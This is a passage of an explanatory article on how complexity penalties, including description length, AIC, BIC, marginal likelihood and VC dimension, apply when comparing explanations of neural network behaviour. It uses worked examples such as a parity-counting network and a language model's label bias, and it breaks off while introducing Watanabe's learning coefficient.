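# Complexity penalties and fitted parameters when comparing explanations of neural network behaviour

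## What it means for one explanation of a network to be simpler than another

A complexity penalty is an amount that a researcher subtracts from an explanation's score because the explanation is large or flexible. Scientists in many fields use such penalties when several explanations fit the same observations. The penalties matter in the study of neural networks because a network has so many parts that researchers can nearly always find an explanation that fits its behaviour, either by adjusting constants or by assuming an internal process that nobody has observed.

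Researchers sometimes reach conflicting explanations of the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), who analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations looked valid. Preferring the simpler one cannot settle such a dispute until researchers agree on what "simpler" means.

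### Networks, likelihoods and bits

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next, and they change with the input. Developers set the weights of a language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts them on a huge body of text until the model predicts the next word or word fragment well. Post-training adjusts them further, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers, so that the model follows instructions and declines some requests.

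Researchers can copy every number in a network and replay any of its calculations exactly, yet its overall behaviour remains hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers in this position to a physicist with perfect knowledge of every particle in the universe. The variables that would make sense of the calculations, called features, do not usually correspond to single weights or neurons, so researchers have to hypothesise them and then look for them.

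A researcher can intervene on a network's activations by running the network on an input, overwriting some of the activations with values from a different run, and seeing how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the effect as the network's score on the original run minus its score after the swap. A large effect is evidence that the overwritten part matters to the behaviour.

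The likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to the observed data. If an explanation gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten answers that a network produced, its likelihood is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. A rival that treats every answer as a fair coin flip has a likelihood of 1 in 1,024. Such products soon become tiny, so logarithms are easier to work with. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a fair coin flip and three bits for an event with a probability of 1 in 8. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits, so the total surprise of the ten answers is about 1.5 bits under the first explanation and 10 bits under the coin-flip explanation.

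### Explanations, fitted parameters and unobserved mechanisms

An explanation of a network is a description that is simpler than the network, gives the reason for its behaviour, and predicts what it would do in other cases.

A hypothetical small network takes a string of ten binary digits and answers "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones. It is correct on all 1,024 possible strings. One explanation is that the network contains ten detectors, one per digit. Each detector rotates an internal signal by half a turn if its digit is 1, and a final component answers "odd" if the signal ends up pointing opposite to its starting direction.

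In a real network the turns would not be exactly half a circle, so the researcher picks an angle for each detector, say 179.6 degrees for one and 180.3 for another, to make the explanation match the recorded activations. Each angle is a fitted parameter, a constant chosen to match the data.

Suppose the researcher silences one detector and fewer answers change than the explanation predicts. Perhaps a backup detector took over. Until somebody finds the backup, it is an unobserved mechanism, meaning a part, process or goal that an explanation places inside the network without separate evidence that it is there. A backup is plausible, since Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways. But the researcher added it to rescue a failed prediction, so it should count against the explanation.

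### From the full trace to the one-line summary

The most accurate account of any network is the calculation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the complete record of the steps a network takes on a given input a "straightforward explanation", and they point out that it amounts to a proof that the network produces its output on that input. The record is causal, precise and testable, but it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and offers no new predictions. It is also long, even for small networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Writing down that model's weights at 16 bits per parameter takes about a billion bits.

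A one-line summary is at the other extreme. "It answers 'odd' about half the time" is true of the network that counts ones, and is easy to remember. Used for prediction, it gives each answer a probability of one half, so it removes none of the 1,024 bits of surprise. A slightly longer explanation might sort the inputs into clusters and predict the typical output of each cluster. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a researcher can make this kind of explanation simpler or more elaborate by changing the number of clusters, but it is seldom very accurate for a complex model, and it describes no mechanism.

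For capable systems nobody can have both ends at once. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved an inequality which, leaving out terms of logarithmic size, reads:

expected log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ expected complexity of the correct output

Log-perplexity measures how improbable the model considers the correct output, and the complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. Intuitively, the bound holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's predictions and use them to compress the correct outputs. The length of the explanation plus the log-perplexity therefore cannot be less than the length of the shortest program. If the model predicts well, the log-perplexity is small, so the explanation must be at least nearly as long as that program.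 The bound matters only when correct outputs are long and irregular, so it places no real constraint on the network that counts ones, whose outputs are single words.

For anything like a chatbot, then, a short explanation leaves something out, and comparing explanations for simplicity means little until we set how much they may leave out. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) look for the least complex explanation that stays faithful up to a threshold the user sets. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) also puts closeness to the network before complexity, which it measures with quantities such as the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights.

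Which of two explanations is simpler can depend on how accurately each must reproduce the behaviour. Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of a network's components and the connections (edges) between them that is supposed to produce a behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with one made robust by adversarial training, and counts the edges each needs to reproduce the model's behaviour on a sentence-completion task. The standard model needs fewer edges at 70% recovery, and the two tie between 80% and 85%. At 90% the robust model needs 1,000 edges and the standard model 4,000, and at 95% they need 2,000 and 16,000, so the gap grows from fourfold to eightfold. The standard model's advantage at 70% may not mean much, because according to the paper neither subset reproduces the behaviour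 well enough below 85% to count as a circuit. Thresholds above 85% are demanding, however, because a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

### Three measures of simplicity

Comparing the simplicity of two equally accurate explanations requires deciding what to count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this question within a framework of "explanatory virtues", properties that they regard as reliable signs of truth and draw from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the data it was meant to fit. Fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to observations that were not available when it was devised. The distinction resembles the one between training and test data in machine learning. The framework also includes internal consistency, the ability to unify separate observations,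 and being hard to vary, which means that small changes make the explanation worse. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and they list simplicity among those that current methods often neglect.

Three measures of how simple an explanation of a network is are parsimony, conciseness and Kolmogorov complexity. On each, a lower value means a simpler explanation. Parsimony is the number of entities the explanation posits. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to state it to someone who already holds a given background theory. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

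These measures can disagree even when two explanations fit equally well. For the network that counts ones, compare the rotating-signal explanation with a cruder one, that a single component stores a table of all 1,024 answers. Both match every observation. Suppose it takes 20 bits to name a component and its connections, 1 bit to state a stored answer and 16 bits to state a fitted angle. Suppose also that a program needs about 170 bits to print the table explanation, because a simple loop can count the ones in each string, and about 150 bits to print the repetitive wiring of the detectors in the rotating-signal explanation. The second program must also include all 160 bits of the ten angles, because the angles follow no pattern.

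| Measure | Stored table | Rotating signal | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1 | 11 | Stored table |
| Description length | 1,044 bits | 380 bits | Rotating signal |
| Shortest program | about 170 bits | about 310 bits | Stored table |

Only description length favours the rotating-signal explanation, yet that explanation makes predictions about new cases that the table explanation does not. For example, it predicts that silencing the detector for the fourth digit will flip the answer for exactly the 512 strings whose fourth digit is 1.

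Each measure has a different problem here. Counting entities treats a table of 1,024 answers as one entity, the same as a single detector. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves criticise parsimony for grouping very simple objects with highly complex ones. The length of the shortest program that produces the table reflects a regularity, the counting of ones, that the table explanation never states. No general procedure can compute this length, and it varies with the choice of programming language. Description length depends on the background theory. If the listener already has the word "parity", the table can be described in a few bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this dependence as a matter of definition, using "complexity measure" and "description language" interchangeably.

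Counting the entities in an explanation takes more care than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the number of individual things from the number of kinds of thing. The rotating-signal explanation has eleven individual things but only two kinds, detectors and a final component. The same article describes how positing fewer entities can make a theory more complicated. By positing Neptune before anyone could observe it, astronomers explained the wayward orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Finding the smallest circuit can also be difficult. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a three-component circuit that stops matching the network if any one component is removed, but matches it perfectly if a particular two are removed together. Someone who prunes one component at a time would stop at three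 and report a minimal circuit, even though the smallest has only one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that how to characterise simplicity is "currently an open question for interpretability", and later work has not settled it. Gauderis and colleagues find complexity harder to pin down than faithfulness because it depends on the interpreter's frame of reference, and they use a proxy computed from the model's structure instead. Bushnaq and colleagues title one section with the claim that interpretability demands minimum description length, followed by the question "but of what kind of description?" Barez and colleagues regard the virtues framework as still largely conceptual. Simplicity is not one of the five dimensions they propose for judging explanations of networks (faithfulness of attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability), and they mention it only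 as a trade-off to consider when judging whether people can understand a circuit.

### Likelier to be true, or easier to use

People may prefer simple explanations because they think simpler explanations are more likely to be true, or only because they find them better to work with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the epistemic and methodological versions of Occam's razor and notes that they need different justifications. On the epistemic version, a complexity penalty should change how strongly a researcher believes an explanation, while on the methodological version it should change only which explanation the researcher works with first.

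The more modest argument for simplicity is that simpler explanations are easier to use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, values parsimony because people grasp brief explanations more readily, and treats it as a proxy for tests with real users. But parsimony is only a loose proxy. Suzuki and Wang hold that an explanation must be short for a person to follow it, because human reading and memory are limited, but that being short is not enough. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

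The argument that simpler explanations are more likely to be true relies on there being few short explanations. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out, at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of *k* bits or less. Suppose a network gives *n* yes-or-no answers, and a wrong explanation matches each with probability one half. The chance that any wrong explanation of *k* bits or less matches all *n* is then at most 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ. With 40 answers and a limit of 20 bits, that is about one in a million. With a limit of 60 bits, the bound is useless because there are enough possible explanations for some wrong ones to match by luck.

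Comparing explanations by their length works only if the researcher fixes the description language before seeing the data. Otherwise, the researcher can make any explanation short by coining a term for the observed pattern. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), a paper on finding equations in data, equates the number of bits needed to state a model with the negative logarithm of its prior probability, which is its plausibility before the data come in. A researcher who picks a language in which some explanations are short is therefore already treating those explanations as plausible.

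Some scientists doubt that simplicity is a guide to truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". His warning also applies to networks, because training, like evolution, selects for what works, and no engineer designs the result. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the background assumptions behind it in a particular field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the assumption for networks as the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that without it, explaining networks by their mechanisms is intractable.

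## Statistical rules that charge for fitted parameters

A researcher who trusts simplicity as a guide to truth still needs a rule for weighing it against fit. Statisticians commonly use three: the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the marginal likelihood. All three apply to anything that assigns probabilities to data, including an explanation of a neural network, and they can favour different explanations of the same data.

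Suppose a researcher asks a language model to choose between two equally good options, labelled A and B, 100 times, and it picks A 60 times. On the chance explanation, every choice is an even coin flip. The probability *p* of picking A is 0.5, and there is nothing to fit. On the bias explanation, something inside the model tilts it towards one label by an unknown amount, so *p* could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the researcher has to fit it. Either way, the likelihood of 60 As is

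L(p) = C(100, 60) × p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰

where C(100, 60) is the number of orders in which 60 As and 40 Bs can occur. The best-fitting value, *p* = 0.6, gives a likelihood of 0.0812. Chance gives 0.0108, so the fitted bias makes the data about 7.5 times likelier.

That figure means little by itself. The bias explanation includes *p* = 0.5, so its best fit is never worse than chance and is better for every result except an exact 50–50 split. The rules differ in how much they reduce the improvement to account for fitting *p*.

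### AIC: how well would the fitted explanation predict new data?

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in the early 1970s. For an explanation with *k* fitted parameters and a best-fit likelihood L,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

and a lower score is better. (These rules use natural logarithms, written ln; one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

The penalty corrects for using the same data to fit a parameter and to score it. The researcher chose 0.6 to suit these 100 answers, including their noise, so it fits them better than the model's true frequency would. In large samples, the best-fit log-likelihood exceeds that of the true frequency by an average of half a unit per fitted parameter. On 100 fresh answers the noise will be different, and the fitted value will do worse than the true frequency by another half unit on average. The best-fit log-likelihood therefore overstates the log-likelihood to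 expect on new data by about one unit per fitted parameter. AIC subtracts that unit for each parameter and, by convention, multiplies the result by −2.

Chance scores 9.05 and the fitted bias scores 7.02, so AIC favours the bias by about 2.0.

### The marginal likelihood: how strongly did the explanation predict this result?

The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all possible values of *p*, weighted by their prior probability, whereas AIC takes the likelihood at the best value and applies a penalty. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the average is exactly 1/101, or about 0.0099, because someone who knows nothing about the strength of the bias should regard all 101 possible counts of A, from 0 to 100, as equally likely.

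The chance explanation has no parameter to average over, so its marginal likelihood equals its likelihood, 0.0108. The two explanations are nearly equal, with odds of 1.1 to 1 in favour of chance.

*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives the standard account of why averaging penalises flexibility, which is that a complex hypothesis must spread its predictive probability "more thinly" over the possible data. Probabilities must add up to one, so an explanation that can accommodate many results cannot predict any of them strongly. Chance puts about 96% of its probability on counts from 40 to 60, while the bias explanation puts only 21% there and the rest on lopsided results that did not happen. The two explanations give a count of 60 about the same probability.

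MacKay's own example shows how severe the effect can be. The numbers −1, 3, 7, 11 exactly fit both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with three chosen fractions. The rule "add *n*" has two adjustable whole numbers, the step and the starting value. The cubic has a starting value and three fractions, and nearly every other setting of those fractions would have produced a different sequence. With reasonable ranges for all of these parameters and no initial preference for either rule, MacKay gets odds of about forty million to one in favour of the addition rule.

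He splits the marginal likelihood into two parts:

marginal likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

For one parameter, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the range of values still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range plausible before. For the bias explanation, it is 0.0099 / 0.0812, or about 0.12. In effect, the bias explanation is about eight distinguishable explanations, each with a different strength of bias, and only one remains plausible after seeing the data. The resulting eightfold penalty is slightly larger than the 7.5-fold gain in fit.

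### BIC: an approximation that leaves out the prior

BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, follows from the same split. As the number of observations *n* grows, the range of *p* that stays plausible shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the Occam factor. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) derives the same square-root growth for its own penalty on extra parameters. Taking the logarithm turns 1/√n into −½ ln n. Multiplying by −2, as in AIC, gives

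BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

With 100 answers, the BIC penalty for fitting the bias is ln 100, or about 4.6. The better fit offsets only 4.0 of that, so chance has the better BIC score by about 0.6. With eight or more observations, the penalty per parameter is larger under BIC than under AIC.

The BIC approximation discards every term that does not grow with *n*, including the one that depends on the width of the prior. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, warn against this because ln *n* grows so slowly that the discarded terms could still matter in enormous samples. They recommend estimating the marginal likelihood directly. For a single parameter like a coin's bias, that is a one-line calculation, so there is little reason to use BIC here.

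### Why the verdicts differ

To see how the rules disagree, we can compare the factor by which one extra fitted parameter must improve the likelihood for each rule to favour including it.

| Rule | Charge against log-likelihood | Break-even improvement | Verdict on a 7.5-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.0 | 2.7 times | Bias, by 2.0 |
| Marginal likelihood, uniform prior | 2.1 | 8.2 times | Chance, at 1.1 to 1 |
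| BIC | 2.3 | 10 times | Chance, by 0.6 |

AIC and BIC disagree in this example only because the number of As is between 58 and 60. With 57 As, both would have favoured chance, and with 61, both would have favoured the bias. They also disagree at the mirror-image counts of 40 to 42.

The rules penalize fitted parameters differently because they have different aims. The philosopher Malcolm Forster, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, distinguishes two goals for choosing between explanations: predictive accuracy and probable truth. AIC serves the first, while BIC and the marginal likelihood serve the second. MacKay points out that the log marginal likelihood can also be calculated by predicting each observation from the ones before it and adding up the log probabilities given to what was observed. Under the bias explanation, the forecast for the first answer is 50% A.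 If that answer is A, the forecast for the next is 67%, and after all 100 answers it is 59.8%. The marginal likelihood includes the poor early forecasts, made while the strength of the bias was still unknown, whereas AIC estimates only how well the fitted version would predict new answers.

If a model really does choose at random, AIC will still favour a bias in about 13% of runs of 100 answers, and BIC in about 3.5%. With longer runs, AIC's error rate levels off near 16%, while BIC's falls to about 0.2% at 10,000 answers. A spurious bias found in 10,000 answers will be only a percentage point or so, which hardly matters for forecasting but matters a lot to a researcher about to spend a month looking for the mechanism behind it.

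According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, statisticians tend to see the conflict as a real disagreement rather than just a difference in aims, and one they could resolve by finding out which rule performs best across the widest range of situations. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity was a matter of taste. For the 60 answers, at least, the different aims are enough to explain the different verdicts.

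### What a narrower prior does

Under the uniform prior, a model that always picks A is as plausible as one that picks it 55% of the time. Few people who have worked with language models would agree. Someone who expected a moderate bias would use a narrower range, which would change the marginal likelihood.

| Values of *p* allowed, all equally plausible | Marginal likelihood | Odds |
|---|---|---|
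| 0 to 1 | 0.0099 | 1.1 to 1 for chance |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.0244 | 2.2 to 1 for the bias |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.0476 | 4.4 to 1 for the bias |
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.0812 | 7.5 to 1 for the bias |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.0005 | 24 to 1 for chance |

A precise expectation raises the odds for a bias more if it is right and lowers them more if it is wrong, as the last row shows for someone who expected a bias towards B. No prior can raise the odds for a bias above 7.5 to 1, and reaching that limit requires predicting exactly 0.6 in advance. A researcher who narrows the range after seeing the 60 is fitting the parameter again. AIC and BIC do not account for the precision of the expectation. They give the same result whether the bias could have been anything from 0 to 1 or only from 0.3 to 0.7, because in both cases there is one parameter with a best fit at 0.6.

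The same sensitivity to the prior appears in real data. A Green Tea Press textbook analyses a problem, popularised by MacKay, about a Belgian euro coin that landed heads 140 times in 250 spins. With a uniform prior on the bias, the data favour a fair coin over a biased one by about two to one (a biased-to-fair ratio of 0.47). A prior that favours values near one half gives a ratio of 0.84, and a "cheating" prior that sets the bias to the observed frequency gives 6.1. The textbook concludes that people could reasonably disagree about what "biased" means, and that the evidence is fairly weak on any definition.

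*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) compares two laws for the height of a falling object, a quadratic and a cubic with one extra coefficient. When the extra coefficient could plausibly be large, four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. Most of that comes from the third measurement, which the quadratic law can already predict sharply while the cubic cannot. When background knowledge confines the coefficient to tiny values, the odds are about even. A parameter that can barely change the predictions therefore incurs almost no penalty, even though it adds to the parameter count.

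At the other extreme, a range with no limits makes the comparison meaningless. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but many quantities in explanations of networks, such as the strength of an internal signal, have no natural limits. Once the range covers all the values that fit, doubling its width halves the marginal likelihood. MacKay therefore insists on priors that add up to one when comparing hypotheses. Researchers must therefore commit to how strong a hidden bias might have been before they can calculate the penalty for including it.

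### Two cases for parsimony

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, use Akaike's theorem to argue that data can support a choice between forms of a curve, because they allow an estimate of how accurately each form will predict. The traditional view was that data alone cannot settle this choice, so it must rest on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. Extra adjustable parameters fit noise that will not recur in new data, and Akaike's theorem gives an estimate of how much predictive accuracy is lost as a result. The argument does not require nature to be simple or the preferred explanation to be true. For example, if a trained network picked A 57 times, AIC would still favour the dependable prediction of a probability of exactly one half, even though it is hard to believe that any trained network has exactly that probability.

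This case is weaker for explanations of networks because the theorem covers only further observations from the same source under the same conditions. Suppose the researcher always listed option A first. A bias towards the label A and a bias towards whichever option comes first would then each have one fitted parameter, the same best fit and the same AIC, and they would predict the next 100 answers equally well. Their predictions would differ if somebody swapped the order. An explanation of a network is supposed to predict what happens after changes like that, but AIC only estimates accuracy under unchanged conditions.

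The Bayesian approach compares explanations by the probability that each is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. MacKay argues that this calculation leads to a preference for the less flexible explanation, even for someone who began with no preference. It also gives researchers the odds they usually want, and those odds can take account of anything else they know.

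One objection is that the arithmetic needs a prior probability for chance being exactly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces part of the problem to a dispute between the physicist Harold Jeffreys, who gave simpler laws higher prior probabilities, and the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper pointed out that "it is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "it is a parabola", because every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero. Likewise, *p* = 0.5 is one of the values that the bias explanation allows. Forster raised a similar "sub-family problem", which Dowe, Gardner and Oppy discuss in their defence of Bayesianism. The usual fix is to exclude 0.5 from the bias explanation so that the two explanations no longer overlap, which changes none of the numbers under a uniform prior.

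In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), an exchange with MacKay, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects to calculations that give, for example, a 60% probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. Gelman would rather keep the coefficient and shrink its estimate continuously towards zero. For the 60 answers, that would mean reporting a probable range for the bias instead of choosing between "bias" and "no bias", which is often better. But when the question is whether there is anything to look for, the researcher can reinterpret chance as "too close to one half to matter". If *p* may lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, the marginal likelihood is 0.0111, close to the 0.0108 for exactly one half, so Gelman's objection affects the meaning of the comparison more than the result.

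### Charging twice for the same flexibility

The marginal likelihood already penalizes complexity, so a researcher who subtracts a further penalty risks counting complexity twice. In the running example, the odds in favour of chance are 1.1 to 1. With the same data, adding AIC's penalty would raise them to about 3 to 1, and adding BIC's would raise them to about 11 to 1.

Rougier and Priebe make the point exact. They define an explanation's flexibility as the logarithm of a ratio, the posterior density at the fitted value divided by the prior density there, and prove that

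ln(marginal likelihood) = ln(best-fit likelihood) − flexibility

with no approximation. (For the bias, the densities are 8.2 and 1, which gives the 2.1 in the table of charges.) It follows that charging the best fit with anything other than flexibility amounts to adjusting the marginal likelihood by the difference. In the example, BIC adds a surcharge of 0.2, and AIC gives a refund of 1.1. Rougier and Priebe imagine an auditor asking what deficiency in the marginal likelihood the adjustment is meant to fix. They accept that a good answer may exist in some applications, but they think the person who chose the penalty should have it ready.

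Bayesian writers mostly oppose a routine extra penalty for fitted parameters. Fowlie resolves the question by quoting the statistician Radford Neal, who says that any valid part of Occam's razor "will be applied automatically anyway". In an exchange with Gelman, MacKay calls anyone who favours simpler models for some arbitrary reason "deluded and dangerous".

The word "arbitrary" matters there because Bayes' theorem has a separate place for the prior probability of the explanation as a whole. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) keeps this prior separate from the Occam factor and multiplies the two, and *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) draws the same distinction. If nine out of ten similar models had shown no label bias in earlier tests, the odds in favour of chance would rise from 1.1:1 to about 10:1. This adjustment reflects how rare the bias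 is. It would be double counting only if the researcher lowered the prior for label bias because its strength is adjustable, which the averaging has already penalised. Doubts about whether the proposed mechanism exists at all also belong in the prior.

The marginal likelihood does not account for a researcher's freedom to choose which hypothesis to report. A researcher may have tested ten possible biases, such as towards the label A, the longer option or the option listed last, and written up only the one that fitted. Averaging over *p* for that bias does not correct for the other nine. Dividing the prior probability among all ten would add a penalty for the search, separate from the marginal likelihood's penalty for fitting *p*.

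### Do people penalise flexibility without being told to?

Researchers often compare explanations of networks without a formula, relying only on their sense that one explanation is too adjustable. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) tested whether such intuitions follow the Bayesian pattern.

In one experiment, 178 online participants judged which of two equally common frog-like species a mother and her two young belonged to. All three animals had two red spots. A quarter of "velmos" have two spots. One group learned that "zorgits" always have two, another that they have anywhere from 1 to 4, and another that they have anywhere from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely. Offspring inherit their mother's number, so the young add no evidence, and the correct odds for velmos are 1 to 4, even, and 25 to 1, respectively. The groups' average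 answers were 4.62, 3.95 and 2.55 on a scale from 1 (velmos much more likely, or a much better explanation) to 6 (the same for zorgits), so participants favored zorgits less when the range of possible spot numbers was wider.

Those sums are easy, and the zorgit hypothesis never fits better than its rival once it can vary. The other experiment, with 180 participants, removed both features. In its scenario, trick-or-treaters drew 99 bags of M&Ms and 99 bags of Skittles from one of two pumpkins. Mrs Miller's always holds 160 bags of M&Ms and 140 of Skittles. Depending on the group, Mr Miller's holds 100 of each, a random number of each between 91 and 100, or a random number of each between 1 and 100. If both random numbers were 99, the children emptied Mr Miller's pumpkin, which is a perfect fit. Average support for his pumpkin still fell as the range widened, from 4.34 with fixed numbers to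 3.39 with the narrow range and 2.51 with the wide one.

In both experiments, the adjustable hypothesis had the same number of parameters in the two random conditions, and only the range of those parameters differed. AIC and BIC would penalise it equally in both, as Blanchard and colleagues note, so on this point participants' intuitions were closer to the marginal likelihood. But their preferences were much weaker than the correct odds warranted. In the widest conditions those odds were 25 to 1 for the frogs and 104 to 1 for the sweets, yet the average ratings were nearly identical, about midway between a slight and a moderate preference. Only 11 participants in the frog experiment and 19 in the sweets experiment mentioned anything related to flexibility when explaining their choice.

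Blanchard and colleagues also acknowledge that they made flexibility easy to judge, because the competing hypotheses had the same form and participants knew the full range of every parameter. A researcher comparing two explanations of a network usually has neither advantage, since the explanations may propose different mechanisms and nobody has specified how strong a hidden bias could have been.

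## Where counting parameters misleads

AIC and BIC penalise an explanation's flexibility by counting its fitted parameters, regardless of what those parameters do. This is reasonable only if each parameter adds about as much flexibility as any other, but a single parameter can add an unlimited amount.

### One constant that fits everything

In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published an equation with one adjustable constant that can match any scatter plot as closely as anyone likes. He demonstrated it on a drawing of an elephant. Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) reports that the constant needs "extreme precision" and that Piantadosi called the equation "not novel mathematically". Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, takes apart a formula of the same kind:

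f(x) = sin²(2^(τx) × arcsin √α)

Here *x* = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the data points, τ is the number of binary digits of accuracy for each point, and α is the only fitted parameter.

The parameter α contains the data. Suppose the data are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875, which in binary are 0.101, 0.010 and 0.111. Joining the binary digits gives 0.101010111, or 0.669921875 in decimal. Its first three binary digits are the first data point. Multiplying by 8 moves every binary digit three places to the left, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.359375, whose first three binary digits are the second data point. Repeating both steps leaves 0.875, the third. In the smooth formula, the power of 2 moves the digits and the sine drops the whole number, because a sine wave repeats.

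Storing the data in a constant does not compress it. Boué calculates that 1,000 points at 8 bits each require a constant of about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. The formula also cannot predict anything beyond the stored points, because the digits after those encoding the last point are arbitrary.

The same trick works on the hypothetical network that counts ones. One constant with 1,024 binary digits can store all the network's answers, while the rotating-signal explanation needs ten fitted angles. Both explanations give every observed answer a probability of 1, so AIC and BIC favour the constant, which has fewer parameters.

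The marginal likelihood reverses this ranking. If every constant between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that its first 1,024 digits match the answers is 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, no better than guessing each answer with a coin flip. The angles can each be wrong by up to 9 degrees without changing any answer, provided the final component answers according to whichever direction is closer. If every angle is equally plausible beforehand, at least 1 setting in 20¹⁰ gives all the right answers. The penalty is therefore at most 43 bits for the angles, compared with 1,024 for the constant.

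But the marginal likelihood is hard to calculate for an explanation with many constants, so statisticians have looked for other ways to measure flexibility.

### Counting the patterns an explanation could fit

An explanation's flexibility can be measured by how many different data sets it could have matched. For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that can be given every possible combination of answers by adjusting the constants. The rule "answer yes if the input is above *t*" has a VC dimension of 1, because with two inputs, no value of *t* gives yes for the lower and no for the higher. The family of sine curves sin(α*x*) also has one constant, but its VC dimension is infinite, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*.

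This measure is also called capacity. A theorem shows that if a set of rules has finite capacity, then with enough data a rule's error on the observed cases is probably close to its error on new cases from the same source, whatever the source. There is no such guarantee when the capacity is infinite.

However, capacity is a property of a set of rules, and a set with low capacity can contain complicated rules. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, shows this with a deliberately absurd set. He numbers all possible rules and allows only those whose number is *m* to the power *m*ᵐ, for a prime *m* no larger than the number of observations. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but with 100 observations there are only 25 of them. Because there are so few, however long they are, the probability that any rule with an error rate of 10% or more gets all 100 observations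 right is below 0.07%.

To judge an explanation of a network by capacity, a researcher has to list the other explanations that were available. Published explanations seldom come with such a list. It should include any explanation the researcher would have accepted if the data had come out differently, such as a backup detector, a different final component or a stored table.

### Counting effective parameters

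The blog post *Half of a parameter* introduces another repair, which keeps the parameter count but allows fractions, so that a parameter with little room to vary counts as less than one. A common definition bases the count on how closely the fit follows the data. When an observation changes, some fraction of the change carries over to its own fitted value, and the count is the sum of these fractions over all observations. In the example of a language model that picked option A 60 times out of 100, the fitted probability is the plain average, so each answer contributes 1/100 and the total is one parameter. If the researcher also gives weight to earlier tests, treating them as 100 further answers, half of them A, the estimate becomes 110/200, or 0.55. Each new answer then contributes 1/200, and the total is half a parameter. With 10,000 new answers, the total would be 0.99, because the earlier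 tests would hardly affect the estimate.

On this definition, the one-constant formula correctly counts as having about as many effective parameters as data points, because each fitted value follows its own point. But the number describes a fitting procedure applied to particular data. When a researcher revises an explanation by hand after each failed prediction, there is no written procedure, so nobody can calculate how different the explanation would be if the network had behaved differently.

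### The learning coefficient

Parameter counts can also be too high. In a neural network, many settings of the weights often produce exactly the same function, and BIC still charges for every weight. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, corrects this. A model is singular if, for example, different parameter settings can give identical predictions. For such models, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives Watanabe's formula in full. Without its smaller terms it reads

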